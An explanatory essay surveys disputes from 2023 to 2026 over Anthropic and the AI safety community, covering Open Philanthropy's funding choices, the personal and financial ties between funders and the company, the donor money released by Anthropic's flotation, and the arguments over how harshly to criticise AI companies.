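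Habryka thought the reversal discredited a strategy as well as Anthropic. In 2023, he had wanted people to tell governments that AI was already moving too fast and to press for limits on the computing power used in training. Others preferred to measure what models could do and rely on policies like Anthropic's. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding went into the second plan. Some people in the thread thought he was overstating this and that the main evaluation groups had changed course at least a year earlier. But one participant conceded that Habryka's view of these policies had held up better than their own.

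Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political will to slow AI had fallen short of his hopes, which he thought counted even more heavily against calls to pause immediately. Habryka replied that he had never expected much support and that there was now about as much as he had predicted in 2023, or slightly more. He had never thought a short pause would do much good on its own, and wanted one mainly because it would make later pauses more likely.

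### What Open Philanthropy would pay for

If most of the field followed the wrong plan, its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had a lot to do with it. One critic, who was milder than Habryka about most things, thought it had steered people towards evaluations and scaling policies because it trusted the labs too readily. The critic had also seen it try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers plainly to policymakers, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced. But the critic credited it with building much of the field, and thought some of its gatekeeping might have prevented harm.

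Habryka's own explanation had more to do with reputation. On a 2025 podcast with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, he argued that around mid-2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz became more worried about how his giving looked. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. From then on, Habryka said, a good project also had to carry an obviously low risk of embarrassment, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead, which they read aloud at the end.

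Some of this is well documented. In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected groups for the surprise and said it would need stronger reasons to recommend grants that took up much of Good Ventures' limited attention. It also called the field's dependence on one funder a structural risk. Habryka had complained that Open Philanthropy would not pay for AI policy work even slightly right of centre. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of such work, case by case, which suggests that the restriction had been real and had since loosened.

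Moskovitz himself gave the best support for Habryka's account. In the EA Forum discussion of the announcement, he agreed with Habryka that his own decisions had had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, though he said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it. His reasons for the decisions went beyond fear of bad publicity. He did not fully believe in some of the work, such as insect welfare. Every cause took some of his energy, and he was already anxious about retribution for his political giving. He wanted other donors to take over what he was dropping.

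In his longest criticism of Open Philanthropy, a LessWrong comment, Habryka wrote that he could think of almost nobody who had shaped AI safety or rationality and could still get its money for the work they thought most important. He later admitted a few probable exceptions. He thought grantees could criticise OpenAI freely, because Open Philanthropy had no friendship with the company left to protect after the fight over Sam Altman's firing. He considered criticising Anthropic slightly risky, especially for anyone who said it was harmful and should stop, but thought a mixture of praise and blame was fine. In his view, the worry about reputation did more damage elsewhere. Although he was one of the funder's harshest critics, he did not claim that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic explained its choices.

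### Shares, friendships and jobs

Others put much more weight on the ties between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Years earlier, he had shared a house with Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy. One writer thought friendships like these could distort judgement more than money does. In the thread on version 3, another reader was astonished that people could write so much about Karnofsky's reasoning without mentioning how much his household stood to gain when Anthropic went public.

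One LessWrong commenter, who kept spreadsheets, guessed that about 55% of the safety talent in effective altruism worked at Anthropic, weighting people by how talented the commenter thought they were. Another reader doubted the figure and pointed out that people in the Bay Area can live and work closely together while holding very different views.

Carlsmith is an example of both the ties and the independence. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI might seize power, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to help design Claude's character. He thought the work suited him unusually well, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how one worked. He believed Anthropic did more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can set good examples, study the latest models and warn the public. But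 he was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic acting well even when that would cripple its business.

Carlsmith took up two objections about whether Anthropic's critics can stay independent. The first was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI. They may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and if it goes wrong, much of the field goes wrong with it. He accepted that this was a real drawback and said he was mostly "biting the bullet".

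He had negotiated terms before joining Anthropic that bore on the concern about muted criticism. The company would have to approve what he published about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though he would keep its communications staff informally updated. He also expected subtler pressures from colleagues, confidential information and being busy, and said he would treat being unable to write as a strong reason to leave. He meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to quit or to see the shares lose value.

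Carlsmith was unusually blunt in public about the company he was joining. He put the chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future at more than 10%. He wrote that a wiser world would not let Anthropic or any rival try to build superintelligence with what people know now, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race. He also criticised it for having used secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned. Those agreements are the clearest documented case of Anthropic, like OpenAI, restricting what former staff could say. The post is weaker evidence about the effect of working there, since he wrote it before he started.

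One EA Forum reader said the post read like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and thought Carlsmith would do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Most readers who voted on this comment disagreed. Another reader hoped Carlsmith would help outsiders judge how far to trust Anthropic, which is difficult without someone on the inside.

### Tallinn's defence of investing

Tallinn has responded to the criticism that people who fear AI should not own part of it. His policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gave three reasons for it on LessWrong. First, well-known founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would have existed without him, probably funded by venture capitalists. Second, he can give away more when he is richer. Third, his giving matters most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments pay best.

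He accepted that the criticism was fair if he thought of his choice as a policy for everyone who reasons as he does, since founders might struggle if all such investors refused. He mentioned Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer who had turned down a chance to invest. Dai replied that he had not used that argument, and had wanted to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, contributing to something he thought increased the danger, and becoming biased in the company's favour.

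Dai's reasons are harder to answer than the argument about raising money. If Anthropic could have raised the same sum elsewhere, Tallinn mainly contributed his reputation as someone who took the danger seriously. Tallinn agreed that he had hesitated over signalling approval, and that pointing to sympathetic investors might have helped the company recruit its first staff. But he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest.

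### When Anthropic's staff become the donors

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 greatly increased the sums involved. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, based on the offer price. The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will also become rich, although they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. By late November, the company's value had fallen from $1.5 trillion to nearer $1 trillion, which would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about a third. The pledge would still be far larger than anyone's spending on AI safety so far; a year or two earlier, Habryka had estimated the whole field's spending at about $400 million a year.

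An EA Forum writer had warned earlier in 2026 that this money could capture the groups meant to watch over Anthropic. The writer compared it to a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug does not work. Employees would give to research that fitted their worldview, and groups that wanted the company stopped would grow more slowly, even if nobody at Anthropic threatened anyone.

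The most obvious reply is that Anthropic's thousands of employees are not a bloc. Some dislike version 3 of the RSP, and some may give to groups that want a pause. Many will give to other causes, and Pollard reported that charities working on global health and animal welfare were hoping for a share. An Anthropic employee pointed out on the EA Forum that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from effective altruists. The writer who raised the worry answered that donors need only lean the same way on average, which seems plausible for people who have the same employer, friends and advisers and own stock in the same company.

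The writer also said the worry would be proved right if, within five years, money from Anthropic shares made up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety non-profits and groups that had called for binding limits had grown more slowly than the rest. It would be proved wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The investments, marriages and job moves are on record, but the claim that they silence people is so far mostly inference. Plenty of people criticise Anthropic openly. In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke to protesters outside its offices on the day its shares began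 trading. But Coxon had already left and Adler had never depended on Anthropic for a salary, so their frankness is little evidence that a small non-profit that needs its grant renewed would speak as freely.

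## Disputes over how harshly to criticise AI companies, 2025 to 2026

By late 2025, Anthropic had many critics on LessWrong, who had started to argue with each other about how to criticise it. On 28 November, Mikhail Samin, who heads the AI Governance and Safety Institute, posted *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He accused the company's leaders of breaking or quietly weakening safety commitments, misleading people who relied on them and lobbying against strong AI regulation. He wanted people considering non-safety jobs there to look at the evidence first, and he asked existing staff to consider giving up work on general capabilities or to press for stronger governance.

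Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most detailed objections. He agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that somebody should collect the evidence in one place. But he thought Samin was mainly trying to lower trust in the company, when he should have been trying to work out what was going on there. Ngo argued that leaders sometimes change their minds, so a gap between their words and their actions isn't always deceit. He also objected that Samin called Anthropic untrustworthy without saying whether he was comparing it with other AI labs, companies in general or people in general.

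One of Ngo's examples was the charge that Anthropic was just as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but they might put very different shares of their staff, computing power and executives' time into it, and Ngo could not tell whether Samin knew anything about that. He would have preferred a few charges that Samin could prove, with inferences stated separately. He also thought outsiders underestimate how much lab leaders have to handle at once, and how easily a broadly trustworthy person can neglect something. He admitted that the community had more often made the opposite mistake of trusting the labs too much. Ngo acknowledged that he was not a neutral judge. About two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, and Samin had previously attacked Oliver Habryka and a biotech company founded by friends of Ngo's.

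Samin asked people to point out specific errors and promised to correct them. He said that some people at Anthropic have a detailed explanation for every fact, and that he wanted them to look at many of the facts together and ask what sort of company would produce them. This is a good reason to write a long post, because many broken promises are still evidence that a company tends to break promises, even if each has a reasonable excuse. But the argument works only if the cases are accurate and fairly chosen, and Samin made that hard for readers to check by mixing the evidence with his own conclusions.

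Other replies focused less on Samin's standards of proof. Some readers pointed out that leaders can mean well and still be biased. Others argued that Anthropic's employees owe the world some due diligence about their employer. One reader complained that people were psychoanalysing Anthropic's staff, Samin and Ngo when the best part of the post was its facts.

Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, later gave an inside account of how well-meaning people at Anthropic could be biased. Zarkesh had joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about two years later, partly from doubt that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. Zarkesh still believed that Dario Amodei cared immensely about the world and that the company selected for altruistic people. But people who have built their identity on altruism find it extremely uncomfortable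 to consider that their work might be harmful, and biases are hard to see when colleagues share them. Zarkesh recognised the extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. If that is typical, asking employees to investigate their own employer may not achieve much while they still work there.

### Alfour on enemies

Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, thought the more basic problem was that the nice people on his side would not admit to having enemies. In *How to think about enemies*, he defined an enemy as a group whose interests are in lasting conflict with one's own, where neither side expects to reconcile soon and each can therefore expect the other to work against it. An enemy in this sense doesn't have to be evil or stupid.

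Alfour's example was Greenpeace, which he assumed most of his readers opposed without realising it. They tended to favour nuclear power, carbon capture and carbon offsets as answers to climate change. In 2019, Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations wrote to the US Congress promising to "vigorously oppose" such measures. Alfour argued that nice people see that Greenpeace is full of other nice people, conclude that it is merely mistaken, and lose to it. He thought mean people become so obsessed with opposing Greenpeace that they deny climate change. In Scott Alexander's 2022 essay, Greenpeace had represented the safety researchers who went to parties with Exxon. Alfour had his readers imagine opposing Greenpeace instead, and commenters applied the lesson to OpenAI.

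Alfour thought people could still talk to their enemies. He wanted them to respect the law and their own morals, without insults or damage to property, much as chess players try to beat each other within the rules. He also thought enemies rarely disagree about everything, and credited Greenpeace with raising awareness of climate change. The more two enemies have in common, he thought, the more room they have for compromises and even alliances. He expected an enemy to be more willing to negotiate with someone who had some power to hurt it.

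On this definition, calling an AI company an enemy doesn't rule out working with it. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence and a company that is building it have contradictory interests, however friendly the company's staff are. But they may both want stronger protection against biological weapons or better outside testing, and Alfour would let them work together on that. It is harder to establish that the conflict will last. Anthropic's leaders say they want to slow down if others will, and Samin and his critics were arguing about whether they mean it.

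Alfour's argument was weakest on how people can find out that they have misjudged someone. He called it meek to respond to his argument by asking whether Greenpeace had a point. One commenter spent five minutes looking for Greenpeace's reasons and found a reasonable one, which was that a rich country could pay a poor country's dictator to ruin the local environment. Another thought Alfour's conclusion was probably right but not established, and wanted people to be more thorough before speaking badly of an organisation.

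A thorough critique can still be harsh. Ngo's standard would have allowed Samin to say that Anthropic had broken a particular promise and ought to be ashamed of it. A short post proving one such charge might well have hurt the company more than a long one that its staff could dismiss as spin.

### The argument against promoting enmity

In spring 2026, the LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argued that activists were making the danger from AI worse by encouraging groups to see each other as enemies. The writer did not object to conflict itself, since people in a conflict can still look for a solution that suits them both. Enemies generally stop looking, because each believes that whatever is good for the other is bad for them. The writer argued that groups of people or AIs that expect to have to destroy each other are then more likely to try.

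The writer cared about how often, how forcefully and to whom people say such things, even when they are true. Alice does little harm by telling one uninvolved colleague that two leaders hate each other, but if she tells one of the leaders in a popular social media post that the other wants to destroy him, she may help make it true.

The main example was a tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, during the clash between Hegseth's department and Anthropic. Yudkowsky wrote that the leaders of AI companies would discard Hegseth "like used toilet paper" if they could. The writer doubted this, but was more surprised that none of the top replies had asked whether it was wise to set military leaders and AI developers against each other. In the comments, the writer added that Yudkowsky had called Hegseth's position even worse than Amodei's, which made the warning seem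 less like an attempt to help either man. One reader replied that the writer had misread the tweet, and that Yudkowsky was warning political leaders in general about AI leaders in general.

One commenter objected that enmity is often one-sided. If A already treats B as an enemy and B doesn't notice, B may be better off noticing. People who call the labs enemies usually think they are in B's position. A second commenter argued that B should make the hostility mutual, because A will then have a reason to negotiate. This is close to Alfour's view, and it depends on B having enough power to harm A. Otherwise, as the first commenter pointed out elsewhere in the exchange, A may crush B, or both sides may use their resources to fight instead of to understand where A's plan goes wrong.

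Another objection was that softening what one says distorts the truth. One commenter gave the example of Amodei and Sam Altman, and thought it obvious to anyone who knew the history that their hostility went well beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers hold summits and governance researchers write plans on the assumption that the heads of AI companies can work together about as well as other executives. If everyone politely avoids mentioning the hostility, their plans will fail. The commenter also thought that a community that values truth highly will turn against people who optimise for anything else, even slightly.

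Several readers found any attempt at gentleness unconvincing given what the labs are doing. One compared people building superintelligence to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and said nobody would look for a mutually beneficial arrangement with such a person. Another said nobody will believe a warning of extinction from someone who can't bring themselves to call the people responsible enemies. A reply to the first suggested that critics might satisfy both sides by saying that what the researchers do is terrible and must stop, without telling them that they are terrible people. Researchers who see themselves as villains may feel free to do worse, and their friends may stop trying to persuade them.

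The argument against promoting enmity is plausible, but the writer offered little evidence linking enmity to catastrophe. The examples came mostly from private conversations, and the tweet did not visibly change what Hegseth or Anthropic did. The writer also allowed that the benefits of open discussion might sometimes outweigh the harm, so people have to guess whether they do for each statement.

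Zarkesh's letter suggests that the labs have a similar problem with one another. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it cannot trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worried that this gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, especially Altman and OpenAI, because thinking better of them would make its own speed harder to defend. In late 2026, OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for an agreement to slow down. Labs usually guard these figures, and Zarkesh called the disclosure a real olive branch, while accepting that the measure might also suit OpenAI commercially. Zarkesh feared that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any such measure and would struggle to tell them apart from its own interests. In early December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published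 the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure was easy to game.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers said Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, yet races to achieve it first. They accused it of using its safety image to attract investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good.

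The unusual mix of signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Samin, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the founders of the protest group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement that the coalition's members disagreed on almost everything but all saw the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is good for the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

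A coalition this broad shows that distrust of Anthropic had spread far beyond LessWrong, but it had to use wording that people could sign for opposite reasons. One example is the complaint about self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, whereas someone who wants AI built as fast as possible is more likely to object that it lobbied for regulation at all. A few signers, including xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also had their own companies in the industry.

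Ngo's objections to Samin apply to the statement as well. The signers did not say what a safe AI company would look like or whether any existed. The word "quietly" is also an unfair description of Anthropic's largest retreat, since the company publicly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. The organisers did explain that they had singled out Anthropic, though its rivals were racing too, because it was the only one that presented itself as an AI safety company and used that reputation to get ahead.

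Neither Zvi Mowshowitz nor Habryka was among the signers the organisers listed at the launch. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had credited Anthropic with some bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, though he still thought that culture inadequate. His assessment is compatible with the view that Anthropic is not safe, but its tone is much milder than the statement's.

### A friendly protest

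AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported that around a hundred people stood in the rain outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the flotation. They wanted a ban on AI capable of building more capable AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, was encouraged by the turnout but thought the protesters had been much too nice. Some of their signs were in-jokes, though a more direct one read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" and then grabbed the microphone again to explain that "it" meant recursive self-improvement, not Anthropic.

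Tadepalli thought a reporter would see all this as a family squabble. The obvious worry was that a harsher protest would alienate the people at Anthropic who care about safety. Tadepalli, an organiser of the 2022 graduate student strike at the University of California, replied that most of the students had liked their own advisers and feared hurting them. Nobody softened the message, though, and the professors Tadepalli spoke to understood that the strike was not personal.

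The comparison is encouraging but flattering to the protesters. Unlike the professors who faced the strikers, many Anthropic researchers would have to give up their life's work to meet the demands made of them. Tadepalli also quoted Jasmine Sun's report in the *New York Times* that some employees had asked whether Anthropic should stop training better frontier models even if its competitors did not. Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the idea and urged staff to stop listening to outside activists. Some employees were evidently open to the argument, but Sun did not report whether a louder or a friendlier crowd would have helped them more.

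### Judging Anthropic by its own plan

Two longer criticisms that month were about whether Anthropic's behaviour made sense on its own terms, rather than whether it was an enemy. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) the day after the release of the statement, which he had signed. He granted that he did not know what someone should do if they believe that superintelligence is coming regardless and that they could build it more safely than their rivals. But he was sure that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

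Soares thought Amodei was failing in this duty and cited, among other evidence, a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Jacob Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost at once. Soares called the company's communications "slimy". His charge is easier to assess than a general claim of untrustworthiness because he set a clear standard, that a leader who fears extinction should say so when asked, and identified a public occasion on which Amodei fell short of it. Amodei was not simply keeping quiet, though, since he had published his call for the industry to slow down that same month.

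On 29 November, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) criticised Anthropic's overall plan in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*. CA23 inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that it meant to race to the most capable AI it thought it could control, pause to use up its lead on alignment research, then let AI improve itself very rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that ends the danger. CA23 considered this plan deeply flawed, but first set out six points in its defence.

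CA23 thought that making humanity safe from AI is very hard and that Anthropic had one of the few complete plans for doing it. If the risk of misaligned AI were negligible, the plan might even be the best available. CA23 also thought that people today are not especially moral, which could be a reason to let Anthropic gain power. Anthropic's models, in CA23's view, were obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways, its commercial success gave it influence over policy, and it had probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

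The first criticism was about timing. CA23 expected that, on its current course, Anthropic would reach the crucial point with a lead of less than a month. If so, the plan would fail even if everyone at Anthropic were honest and brave, because a few weeks of alignment research would have to make up for all the earlier racing. A company with a two-year lead could follow the same plan much more safely. CA23's objection therefore doesn't depend on Samin's claims about character, and Anthropic could answer it by showing that its lead is longer or that it needs less time.

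How much time alignment needs depends on how hard it is, a question that had also divided readers when Lightcone closed its offices. Another LessWrong writer had tried to reconstruct Anthropic's thinking in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. The first belief listed was that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard, followed by a fear of totalitarian regimes misusing AI and a preference for quick experiments over trying to think too far ahead. Someone who accepts all of that will find Anthropic's speed sensible, and criticism of its manners or broken promises will not change their mind.

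The case against Anthropic also fails to establish what would have happened without it. Zarkesh thought the company had significantly accelerated the race by pushing the frontier, pressuring OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers models to learn from. One LessWrong commenter, who was unsure whether Anthropic had done good on balance, replied to a similar argument that showing the company sped up AI isn't enough. A critic also has to show that the alternative would have been better, when it may have been the same race with a less careful company in Anthropic's place.

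### Whether the tone has hardened

People seem to have become harsher about the labs after 2023. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, judging by its title, was probably written before the first Claude came out. It was posted on the EA Forum by an anonymous user, who deleted most of the text. One reader replied that people at Anthropic were probably already thinking about such things and that the post might not be needed. Another thought that many newcomers to AI safety liked Anthropic by default because of its links to effective altruism. Samin's readers were much less deferential, and even his main critic agreed that Anthropic had behaved badly.

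In March 2023, EA Forum readers were already upvoting Habryka's view that founding an organisation like OpenAI did more harm than the FTX fraud. The harshest views of 2026 are not obviously harsher than that. The target has changed more clearly, since Anthropic's flotation and its dropped promise to pause drew much of the anger once directed at OpenAI.

Karma scores are of little help in judging how LessWrong users' attitudes to the labs changed. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* had 111 points a day after it appeared, Soares's post had 35 on its first day, and Tadepalli's call for a tougher protest had 4 when no one had yet commented on it. Readers may have preferred a long criticism that also acknowledged Anthropic's merits, but the posts differed in length, age and purpose, and their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. There seems to be no survey of users' attitudes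 to the labs over these years and no count of critical posts, so the claim that attitudes generally hardened rests on examples.

Under the post about promoting enmity, one reader complained that LessWrong had become so radical that its users called people evil for estimating the risk differently, which drove away the AI researchers they needed to persuade. Someone replied that the complaint was about a single commenter, with whom other readers had heavily disagreed. The first reader still thought the site had more people like that.
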